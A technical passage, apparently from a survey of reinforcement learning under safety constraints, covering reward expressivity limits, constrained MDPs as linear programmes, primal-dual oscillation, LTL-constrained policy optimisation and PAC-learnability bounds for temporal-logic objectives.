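| 2 | 1 | yes | $a_2+b_1$ |
| 1 | 1 | no | $a_1+b_1$ |
| 2 | 2 | no | $a_2+b_2$ |

The values of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher values than both unacceptable ones. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, all four are optimal.

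The more general reason, which the repair loop also relied on, is that under any local reward, a policy that isn't optimal can always improve by changing its action in a single state. It must therefore be possible to get from one acceptable policy to the others through single-state changes without passing through an unacceptable one. Here the two acceptable policies differ in both states, so every route between them passes through an unacceptable policy.

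Abel and colleagues turn this into an efficient algorithm. It compares the acceptable policies only with policies that are one change away, and either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They tested it on random lists of policies in environments with about four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no suitable reward, and such lists were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The algorithm requires the transition probabilities and a list of acceptable policies, so a designer who can use it already knows a good policy.

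The two-state counterexample arises because the second state doesn't record the first action. An automaton can add that record, and then a reward of 1 for choosing a different action the second time is enough. The one-decision task has no past to record, so an automaton doesn't help. The theorem by Abel and colleagues doesn't apply to it either, because "always B" is the only deterministic policy that meets the cap, and any penalty above 5 makes it the only optimum.

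Skalse and Abate also ask whether a reward can reproduce a complete ranking of policies, including randomized ones. Under a cap, policies that meet it rank above those that break it. Those that meet it are ordered by what they earn, and those that break it by how rarely they fail. In the one-decision task, policies rank higher as $p$ increases from 0 to 0.5, then lower as it increases further. The expected value of any local reward is linear in $p$, so it cannot do the same. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single reward can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards can. A cap therefore has no equivalent reward unless the two original rewards rank all policies the same way, or the threshold lies at or beyond one end of the range that policies can reach.

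Requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly is stricter than requiring it to have the right optimal policy. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement by arguing that learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the others correctly. The one-decision example doesn't depend on this argument, because even the optimal policy is wrong in that case.

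The ranking also conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice. These imply that a mixture of two options never ranks above both of them, but under the cap the fair coin ranks above both A and B. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, aims to specify all the conditions a goal must meet for rewards to express it. According to Skalse and Abate, it adds one axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

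Aversion to risk causes a similar problem. A designer might prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists would represent this preference with a curved function such as the square root, which gives 2.24 for the certain total and 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that local rewards can't represent such preferences in general. If two local rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, including runs that the environment makes impossible, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one total is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. In a task with one step, a designer could replace each reward with its square root. Over several steps, the value of one more point depends on how many the robot already has, and a local reward can't depend on that.

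### Counting how often the robot uses each action

A designer who knows the model can find the best policy under a cap without turning the cap into a penalty. An MDP with one reward to maximize and limits on other expected totals is a *constrained MDP*. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) explains how to solve one by choosing how often each action occurs instead of choosing the policy directly.

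Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted if the task uses discounting. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability of starting in $s$, and $f(s,a)$ the probability that the action leads directly to failure. The problem is then to maximize

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_a x(s,a) &= \mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,P(s\mid s',a') \quad\text{for every } s,\\
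\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,f(s,a) &\le \delta, \qquad x(s,a)\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint requires the robot to act in each state as often as it arrives there. The second caps the probability of failure. Every expression is linear in $x$, so this is a *linear programme*, which standard software can solve to a global optimum. In each state, the policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to its count there.

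The robot with the charger and the pit is a good example. Suppose it may fall into the pit with probability at most 0.08 and should reach the charger in as few moves as possible. Leave out waiting, and let $x_D$ and $x_C$ be the expected numbers of driving and creeping moves. Creeping leaves the robot at the start with probability 0.6, so the first constraint is $x_D+x_C = 1+0.6\,x_C$, or $x_D = 1-0.4\,x_C$. The probability of falling into the pit is

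$$0.1\,x_D + 0.02\,x_C = 0.1-0.02\,x_C,$$

which meets the cap if $x_C$ is at least 1. The number of moves is $1+0.6\,x_C$, so the best choice is $x_C=1$ and $x_D=0.6$. The robot then drives with probability $0.6/1.6=0.375$ at each step. The reachability probability was a curve in $q$, but as a function of these counts it is a straight line.

The policy "creep once, then drive" has the same counts. After creeping, it is still at the start with probability 0.6, and then it drives. Both policies fall into the pit with probability 0.08 and take 1.6 moves on average. Szepesvári proves that every policy with memory has the same counts as some policy without memory. For a given model, memory therefore can't improve on the linear programme's answer, although here it makes randomness unnecessary.

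A cap also makes the best action in one state depend on what happens elsewhere, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy is best from every starting state. Suppose half of all runs in the one-decision task end safely before the robot has to choose. The robot can then always take A in the other half and still fail in only 10% of all runs. Szepesvári gives a similar two-state example. The repair loop evaluated a change in one state without considering how often runs reach that state, but a cap on the total probability of failure makes it necessary to consider that frequency.

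The linear programme requires a known, finite model and a policy that can behave independently in each state, because parameters shared between states would add nonlinear constraints. The same discount factor must also apply to rewards and failures. Szepesvári cites a proof by Feinberg that even deciding whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard when there are many constraints with different discount factors.

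Randomness can be unacceptable in practice, because it is hard to explain to a customer or an accident investigator that the robot chose its action at random. But banning randomness makes the problem much harder. Szepesvári shows this with a map of $N$ cities where the robot earns 1 each time it leaves its home city. A deterministic policy without memory either never returns home or returns every $m$ steps, which earns a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma^m)$. Two constraints can force this total to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. The robot then has to return after exactly $N$ steps, which is possible only if it visits every city once. Deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-complete.

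### Adjusting the penalty during training

A learner that doesn't know the model can't write down the linear programme, so the usual method is to adjust the penalty $c$ during training. After each round, the learner raises $c$ if the policy failed more often than the cap allows and lowers it if the policy failed less often. The penalty is a *Lagrange multiplier*, and methods that update the policy and the multiplier together are called *primal-dual*.

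Suppose that in the one-decision task the program changes $c$ by ten times the difference between the failure probability and the cap, and that the learner finds the best policy for each new penalty. At $c=4.5$ the best policy is "always A", which fails with probability 0.2, so $c$ rises to 5.5. The best policy is then "always B", which never fails, so $c$ falls back to 4.5, and the two policies alternate forever. Averaged over all rounds, the robot earns 0.5 and fails with probability 0.1, as it should, but no single policy from training achieves both. If training stops after an odd round, the final policy fails twice as often as the cap allows. Changing $c$ in smaller steps doesn't help, because the best policy still switches whenever $c$ crosses 5.

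Small policy updates avoid the jumps but not the oscillation. Suppose $p$ starts at 0.5 and $c$ at 4, and each update changes $p$ by 0.01 times its slope and $c$ by the difference between the failure probability and the cap. The failure probability then swings between about 0.08 and 0.12 in cycles of about 314 updates, and the swings grow by about 6% per cycle. The policy exceeds the cap about half the time.

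Szepesvári compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, every strategy earns zero on average, but only the uniform one gives the opponent no reason to change. Similarly, at $c=5$ every mixture of A and B has the same total, but only the fair coin leaves $c$ unchanged. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) applies the same idea to a wider class of goals, those that are convex functions of how often the robot takes each action in each state. The paper shows that no fixed reward can express this class in general, and recasts the problem as a game between the policy and a changing reward.

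Guarantees for primal-dual methods often apply to the average over training. The proof in *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025), for example, is for a policy that picks uniformly at random among all the policies from training. Its expected rewards and failures equal the averages over those policies because both are linear in the counts. But using it requires storing all those policies, and a robot that draws "always A" fails with probability 0.2 on that run. Averaging the policies' neural network weights instead would generally give a policy with different counts.

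*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) aims for a final policy that is good in itself. In its experiment, a standard primal-dual method oscillated, and its last policy violated the constraint. PID Lagrangian, an established alternative, hardly oscillated but ended far from the best reward. The paper's two new methods came close to the best policy. The first oscillated initially, but regularization dampened the oscillation. The second is optimistic, meaning each update uses a prediction of the next one, and it hardly oscillated.

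A common form of regularization is a small bonus for randomness. If the bonus is 0.1 times the entropy of the policy, the best mixture in the one-decision task for a given penalty is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-0.2c)/0.1}}.$$

The probability of taking A now changes smoothly with $c$, and at $c=4.5$ it is 0.73 instead of 1. The same penalty update as before moves $c$ from 4.5 to 4.96 and then to 5.00, where $p=0.5$. A fixed penalty of 5 would now be enough to make the fair coin the only optimal policy, but only because the bonus depends on the policy's own probabilities, and a local reward can't depend on them. In larger problems the bonus also lowers the reward earned somewhat. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyzes how far policies trained with a regularized objective can violate their constraints.

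The designer could also drop the fixed penalty per failure. Subtracting 25 times the square of the failure probability makes the objective in the one-decision task $p-p^2$, which is largest at $p=0.5$. The penalty for an additional failure is then 5 for a robot that tosses a fair coin and 10 for one that always takes A, so it depends on the rest of the policy. Skalse and Abate suggest using policy gradient on objectives of this kind, which are smooth functions of several expected totals.

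### A formula first, and cost second

Some methods replace the numerical cap with a strict order of priorities. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) restricts the choice to policies that satisfy an LTL formula with the highest achievable probability, then chooses among them by cost. With "never fail" as the formula, this rule would select "always B" in the one-decision task.

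The paper's example is a computer network with two routes for a packet. On the first, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on. On the second, a hacker steals the packet with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it alone. The requirement is that nobody interferes, so the second route is better. But suppose the designer uses a long-run average cost, with $R$ per step after the packet arrives and $S$ per step after a theft. The first route costs $R$ and the second $pS+(1-p)R$, so the second is cheaper only if theft costs less than arrival. (An automaton that remembered whether someone had read the packet would remove this particular difficulty.)

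The method by Voloshin and colleagues works on the product of the environment and an automaton. It assumes a simulator that can sample any action in any state, positive costs, and a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, which it needs for a reason that the next case explains. It has four steps:

1. The program samples every state and action often enough to find out which transitions are possible.
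2. It finds the regions where the robot can stay forever and keep visiting an accepting state.
3. For each region, it plans a cheap policy that stays inside.
4. It plans a route from the start to these regions, with reliability first and cost second.

In the third step, there may be no best way to mix low-cost behavior with behavior that satisfies the formula. In one of the paper's examples, the lowest-cost loop inside a region costs 4 per step but never visits the accepting state, while choosing at random among the safe actions costs 5 and visits it again and again. A robot that mostly follows the loop and occasionally acts at random satisfies the formula with certainty at a cost close to 4. Reducing the share of random actions always lowers the cost, but a share of 0 violates the formula.

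Voloshin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy comes within chosen tolerances of the best satisfaction probability and the best cost. This guarantee requires many samples. One term in the sample count grows with the fourth power of the inverse tolerance for satisfaction, so halving that tolerance multiplies the term by 16.

The method needed far fewer samples in practice than in theory. In a small Pacman game, where the agent had to collect food and avoid a ghost, the theory required about 350 samples of each action in each state just to find the safe regions, but 11 were enough for a good policy. The method's satisfaction probability approached 1 much faster than that of either baseline, a Q-learning method called LCRL and a version of it with hand-made progress rewards. On a simplified mountain car task, where a car must reach a flag, LCRL failed and the version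 with progress rewards did fairly well. In Pacman every policy that avoided the ghost was equally good, so that experiment mainly tested whether the agent obeyed the formula, not how well it reduced cost.

Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, adapt the problem to neural network policies and continuous movement. The learner maximizes the ordinary reward plus $\lambda$ times a reward for visiting accepting states, which discounts only the steps that earn it. A fixed weight can work here because the requirement is to satisfy the formula as well as possible, so the right policy lies at an extreme. Shah and colleagues prove that any

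$$\lambda > \frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)}$$

is enough, where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ limit the ordinary reward per step and $\varepsilon$ is a gap in formula reward between the best policies and all others. For the one-decision task with only A and B, the range of rewards is 1, the gap is 0.2 and nothing happens after the first step, so the formula gives $\lambda>5$, the same threshold as before. If the robot may mix, some policies are arbitrarily close to "always B" and the gap disappears. The theorem then no longer applies, although in this task a weight above 5 still works. The weight can also be very large. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.01, it must exceed 10,000.

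In practice nobody knows the gap, so Shah and colleagues tune $\lambda$ by experiment. They also found that the learner often optimized only the ordinary reward, which it received from the beginning, because it almost never reached an accepting state. Their remedy, *CyclER*, rewards progress through the automaton. It first lists all the paths and cycles that lead to an accepting state. After each run, it picks the one on which the run made the most progress and divides a reward of 1 equally among its steps. Suppose the robot must visit red, green and yellow areas again and again, and a run has reached red and then green. On the path "red, then green, then yellow", that run earns 2/3. On the path "red, then green and yellow at once", it earns only 1/2, so CyclER uses the first. The learner can't collect reward for the same step twice before it reaches an accepting state, so it gains nothing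 by going back and forth.

The experiments used a flat world with coloured areas and two simulated robot tasks, in which the robot had to visit zones or press buttons repeatedly. LCER, the main baseline, rewards only visits to accepting states. TLTL and BHNR use robustness scores. Each cell of the table gives the average number of accepting visits per run, followed by the ordinary reward.

| Method | Flat world | Zones | Buttons |
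|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 / 45.3 | 1.8 / −27.8 | 2.6 / 30.4 |
| LCER | 0 / 103.4 | 0 / −3.8 | 0 / 118.8 |
| LCER without ordinary reward | 0.8 / 30.8 | 0 / −2.7 | 0.6 / 13.2 |
| TLTL | not tested | 0 / −4.0 | 0 / 9.6 |
| BHNR | not tested | 0 / −0.8 | 0 / 35.8 |

For each baseline, Shah and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ that gave the most accepting visits, so a badly chosen weight doesn't explain the zeros. LCER made few visits even without a competing ordinary reward, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from rare rewards, as in the 20-step procedure. However, the results count visits in runs of limited length and don't include the probability that a policy satisfies the formula or how often it enters a forbidden area.

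In the flat world, CyclER's results jump as the weight $\lambda$ changes, much as they do in the one-decision task. At $\lambda=100$ and 200, the policies averaged 0 accepting visits and earned ordinary rewards of 63 and 70. At 300 and 400, they made about two accepting visits per run and earned 37 and 34. None of the four weights produced a policy between these two outcomes, although Shah and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as a way to trade one goal against the other.

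### When the policy determines which states are safe

So far, whether a state is a failure hasn't depended on the policy. Skalse and Abate consider *modal* tasks, where the reward depends on what the robot could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a known environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and reward the robot for staying in them. But no single reward is right for all environments, unless what the robot could do makes no real difference to the task.

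Nested PCTL requirements go further and, as in the example from the introduction, depend on what the robot *would* do under its policy. Suppose that a robot enters a workshop with probability $g$ and otherwise goes home, where it is safe and earns nothing. In the workshop it faces the choice between A and B from before, and takes A with probability $p$. It must satisfy

$$P_{\ge 0.9}\,\Box\,\big(P_{\le 0.1}\,\Diamond\,\text{failure}\big).$$

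The formula requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the run always stays in states from which the failure probability is at most 0.1. The workshop is safe in the modal sense because the robot could always choose B there, but under this formula it counts as safe only if $p$ is at most 0.5.

- If $p\le 0.5$, only an actual failure breaks the condition. This happens with probability $0.2gp$, which is at most 0.1, so every $g$ is acceptable. The best policy has $g=1$ and $p=0.5$ and earns 0.5.
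- If $p>0.5$, entering the workshop already breaks the condition, so $g$ can be at most 0.1. The best policy has $g=0.1$ and $p=1$ and earns 0.1.

The second policy is a local optimum. The robot can't raise $g$ without violating the formula, and lowering $p$ a little only reduces its reward. It would have to lower $p$ to 0.5 before it could enter the workshop more often. Local search stops at 0.1, although the model is known, the parameters are independent and a policy that earns 0.5 exists. With a simple cap of 0.1 on the probability of failure, the same search could raise $g$ to 0.5 and earn 0.5, so it gets stuck because of the nesting.

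In this example, a designer could solve one linear programme assuming the workshop is safe and another assuming it isn't, then take the better result. With 20 workshops, there would be about a million combinations of assumptions.

No efficient method can avoid such a search in every case, unless P equals NP. To see why, take a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "$x$ is true or $y$ is false". The puzzle is to make every clause true, which is a standard NP-complete problem. We can turn it into an MDP as follows:

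1. Each run starts at a random clause, where the policy picks one of the clause's statements, such as "$x$ is true".
2. The run moves to a state that represents this statement as a promise.
3. It then moves to the state for $x$, where the policy chooses "true" or "false", and the run ends.

The PCTL formula requires that, with probability 1, the run only visits promise states from which the policy keeps the promise with probability 1. A policy without memory must treat $x$ the same way whichever clause the run came from. If the policy satisfies the formula, its choices solve the puzzle, and any solution to the puzzle gives such a policy. An efficient method for finding these policies would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently. A model checker can quickly verify whether a given deterministic policy satisfies the formula, so the difficulty is in finding one that does.

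This proof requires that policies have no memory. A policy that remembers its promise can choose "true" after one clause and "false" after another, and so satisfy the formula even when the puzzle has no solution. The enlarged states that Ohlmann and colleagues use for PCTL safety requirements can give a policy this kind of memory, but they make the model larger.

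## Two environments that no fixed number of samples can tell apart

The repair loop and the shield for safe learning both use known transition probabilities, and the method by Voloshin and colleagues requires knowing how small those probabilities can be. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show why such knowledge is hard to do without.

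Their example is a pair of environments. In the first, a robot stands in a waiting state with two actions. Action 1 takes it to the goal with probability $p$, and action 2 takes it to a trap with probability $p$. Otherwise the robot stays where it is and can try again. In the second, the actions swap roles. In both, the robot must eventually reach the goal. For any $p > 0$, a robot that always chooses the right action succeeds with probability 1, and one that always chooses the wrong action never succeeds.

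The learner doesn't know which environment it is in. A step that leaves the robot waiting is equally likely in both, whichever action the robot took, so it carries no information. A single move to the goal or the trap settles the question, but the chance of seeing one within $N$ steps is at most

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $N=10{,}000$ steps and $p=10^{-6}$, the learner has about a 1% chance of seeing an informative move. Otherwise it has to guess which environment it is in. With ten million steps it would almost certainly see an informative move, but if $p=10^{-9}$, the chance is again about 1%.

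### The theorem and its proof

A learner is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure rate $\delta$, it has probability at least $1-\delta$ of returning a policy whose satisfaction probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The number of samples may grow polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but it can't depend on the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that such a learner exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is *finitary*, which means that for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run decide whether the formula holds. For example, "reach the goal within 1,000 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the goal" and "always stay out of the pit" are not.

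For "eventually reach the goal", the proof has three steps:

1. The robot leaves the waiting state sooner or later, and the action it takes at that moment leads to the goal in exactly one of the two environments. The success probabilities of any policy in the two environments therefore add up to 1, even if the policy has memory. For $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, no policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in both.
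2. If the learner has seen only waiting, its data are equally likely in both environments. In at least one of them, it then returns a good policy with probability at most 1/2.
3. The learner sees only waiting with probability at least $(1-p)^N$. In that environment it fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$, which must not exceed $\delta$.

This gives

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

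No single $N$ is large enough for every $p$. For a failure rate of 10%, the learner needs at least 16 steps at $p=0.1$, about 1,600 at $p=0.001$ and 1.6 million at $p=0.000001$.

To extend the result to all other formulas that aren't finitary, Yang and colleagues prove that every such formula has a particular kind of loop in its automaton. A run that repeats the loop forever satisfies the formula, but a run that leaves by a certain exit violates it, however long it stayed in the loop. (For some formulas the outcomes are reversed.) For "always stay out of the pit", the loop is staying outside and the exit is falling in. Yang and colleagues then label the states of the two environments so that a run satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches the goal.

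An automaton can give a reward of 1 when a finitary formula is satisfied, and a known algorithm for tasks with a time limit then has the required guarantee. But with three states, two actions, a limit of 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the largest term in the general bound is about 180 trillion samples, ignoring constants, logarithms and the automaton's states.

Alur and colleagues proved a similar result at about the same time, for a robot that must stay safe forever. The robot can stay in one room or move permanently to another, and one of the rooms has a tiny probability of failure at each step. They let the learner run forever and count only how many of its policies are bad. Suppose a learner were guaranteed to produce at most $N$ bad policies in any environment. If the failure probability is small enough, the learner almost certainly sees no failure in its first $2N+1$ steps, so its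 policies are the same whichever room is unsafe. Each of those $2N+1$ policies is bad in at least one of the two cases, so in one case more than $N$ of them are bad.

### Why discounted reward escapes

No discounted reward is right for every environment, as an earlier case showed, but discounted reward itself is PAC-learnable. Suppose arrival at the goal earns 1 and $\gamma=0.99$. In the pair of environments, the right action is worth

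$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)},$$

or about 0.0001 at $p=0.000001$, and the wrong action is worth 0. A learner with a tolerance of 0.01 may return either. The choice matters by more than 0.01 only if $p$ is above about 0.0001, and then 16,000 steps are enough to get it right nine times in ten. One sample size therefore works for every $p$. But when $p$ is small, the learner can meet its guarantee with a policy that never reaches the goal.

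*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives the general reason. If a program can compute an objective, the first $H$ steps of a run determine the objective's value to within any chosen error, and the program can work out $H$ from that error. A learner can then ignore everything after step $H$. It can't do this for "eventually reach the goal", because arriving after a million steps counts as much as arriving after one.

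### Fifteen algorithms on the waiting task

Yang and colleagues also tested how well existing algorithms for LTL perform when $p$ is small. They combined Q-learning and two related methods with five ways of turning a formula into rewards, including those of Bozkurt and colleagues and of Hahn and colleagues. They varied $p$ over five values from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best.

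For every $p$, this success rate rose from near 0 to near 1 as the number of samples increased, but the number needed to reach 90% grew steeply as $p$ fell. Yang and colleagues call this growth exponential. However, each $p$ was a fixed fraction of the previous one, so growth in inverse proportion to $p$, as in the lower bound, would also look exponential from one value to the next. A second task, on a grid, gave similar results.

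The experiments illustrate the theorem more than they test it, since the proof already covers all 15 algorithms. Yang and colleagues chose the learning rates and other settings so that every algorithm would converge within 100,000 steps. A user who doesn't know $p$ can't choose settings this way.

### A limit for every learner

None of the 15 algorithms uses policy gradient, but the limit applies to it for the same reason. With a known model, both environments are about as easy for policy gradient as a problem can be. If the robot picks action 1 with probability $x$ at every step, it reaches the goal with probability $x$ in the first environment and $1-x$ in the second. The slope of this probability in $x$ is 1 or −1 everywhere, so there are no flat regions or poor local optima. But without a known model, the learner has no evidence about the sign of the slope until the robot leaves the waiting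 state.

A global search has the same problem, because it would find no difference in the data between "always action 1" and "always action 2". Exploration algorithms such as E³ and R-MAX, which can solve the 20-step chain, don't help because the robot has already tried both actions thousands of times. The proof holds however the learner turns samples into a policy, even if the learner can sample any action in any state.

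The limit also affects the evaluation of a fixed policy. Suppose a robot stays in a room for 10,000 steps without failing. If its true failure probability were 0.0003 per step, it would get through those steps about 5% of the time, so the data can't rule out rates below that with 95% confidence. The robot's probability of staying safe forever is 1 if the rate is 0, but 0 if the rate is any positive constant. Without a further assumption, the sample therefore can't give a useful lower bound on the probability that the robot is always safe. It can support a claim with a time limit, such as that the robot will get through the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.97.

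In the pair, a learner can continue until the robot leaves the waiting state, which takes $1/p$ steps on average, because it knows that the robot will leave eventually. Without this knowledge, a learner in an unknown environment can't distinguish a very rare exit from no exit. For the same reason, a learner that converges to the best policy in the limit can't tell when it is close enough to stop.

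### What a learner would have to know

The most common extra assumption is a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. If the designer knows that none is below 0.001, about 1,600 steps are enough to tell the two environments apart with 90% confidence. After enough repetitions, the learner can conclude that a transition it has never seen probably doesn't exist. Voloshin and colleagues use this to find the regions where a robot can stay. Brázdil and colleagues used the same assumption in 2014, and Ashok and colleagues in 2019. The 2019 algorithm also returns an error bound with its policy, but with too little data that bound can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

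A 2014 method by Fu and Topcu assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible. In the pair, this knowledge would identify the right action without any samples, but it isn't enough in general. Suppose both actions can lead to both places, but one leads to the goal in nine exits out of ten and the other in one out of ten. The possible transitions are then the same in both environments, and the learner again has to wait for exits. The guarantee by Fu and Topcu therefore also depends on how long the process takes to settle into a steady state. A 2023 method by Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi uses a similar quantity, the *mixing time*.

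Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) instead assume a bound on the *expected conditional distance*, the average number of steps to the goal in runs that reach it. If successful runs take 100 steps on average, at most a tenth of them take more than 1,000. Adding a limit of 1,000 steps therefore lowers the success probability by at most a tenth of its value, and it makes the formula finitary. Very rare transitions no longer matter much, because they seldom occur within the limit. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) applies the same quantity to games in which two players take turns.

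For a class of systems with continuous states, staying safe forever also requires a set of safe states that no disturbance can push the system out of. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that without such a set, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. The paper's guarantees depend on such a set and on a further assumption about the system.

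Whether these assumptions are reasonable depends on the task. The robot with the charger and the pit finishes in 2.5 moves on average if it always creeps, so a few thousand runs give a good estimate of its reachability probability. Alur and colleagues note that algorithms for LTL often work well in practice and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible.

### Optimal policies after an unknown stage

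A learner can also work without a fixed number of samples. In 2021, Alur and colleagues left open whether any learner converges to the best policy for every LTL formula. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* later gave such a learner, based on average rewards. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a stronger result for reachability, using the staged method from the case on discounting. At stage $k$, this method assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least $2^{-k}$.

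The method uses this assumption to decide whether a loop has an exit. After $n$ samples of an action, the learner has missed an exit of probability $2^{-k}$ with probability at most $(1-2^{-k})^n$. To keep this below 1% at stage 10, the learner needs about 4,700 samples of each action. In the pair with $p=0.000001$, it would then almost always conclude, wrongly, that the robot can never leave the waiting state. The assumption first becomes true at stage 20, when the same test needs about 4.8 million samples of each action.

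Once $2^{-k}$ is small enough, stage $k$ has probability at most $2^{-k}$ of returning a non-optimal policy. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail and every later policy is exactly optimal. Ordinary convergence is weaker, because it allows policies that keep improving without ever becoming optimal.

How small $2^{-k}$ must be depends partly on the gap between the best policy and the next best, which Palasamudram and colleagues bound from below by

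$$(2D)^{-2|A||S|}\,2^{-2|S|},$$

where $D$ is the largest common denominator of the probabilities for any one state and action. For the pair with $p=0.000001$, this is about $4\times10^{-78}$, although the real gap is 1. A designer who relied on the bound would wait until stage 258 instead of stage 20, and would have to know $D$ in the first place.

They tested the method on nine standard models, with ten trials on each. They called the number of runs the theory requires "astronomically large" and used a much smaller one, so the proof doesn't cover the program they ran.

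| Model | States | States visited | Best probability | Learned policy | Stage reached | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 272 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 397,467 |
| CSMA | 1,038 | 93% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569 million |
| Firewire | 623 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 3.4 million |
| IJ 3 | 7 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| IJ 10 | 1,023 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 822,547 |
| Pacman | 498 | 47% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 10 million |
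| Dining philosophers | 956 | 46% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin | 27,766 | 4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 14% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |

Good policies usually appeared by stage 2, when the method still assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/4. The Zeroconf result is not evidence of learning, because every policy is optimal when the best probability is 0. For the dining philosophers, the learned policy reached the goal with probability 1 from stage 2, but the method's lower and upper bounds on the best probability began to converge only around stage 16. Palasamudram and colleagues could recognize the early success because they knew the best value, but a learner in an unknown environment would have to rely on the bounds alone.
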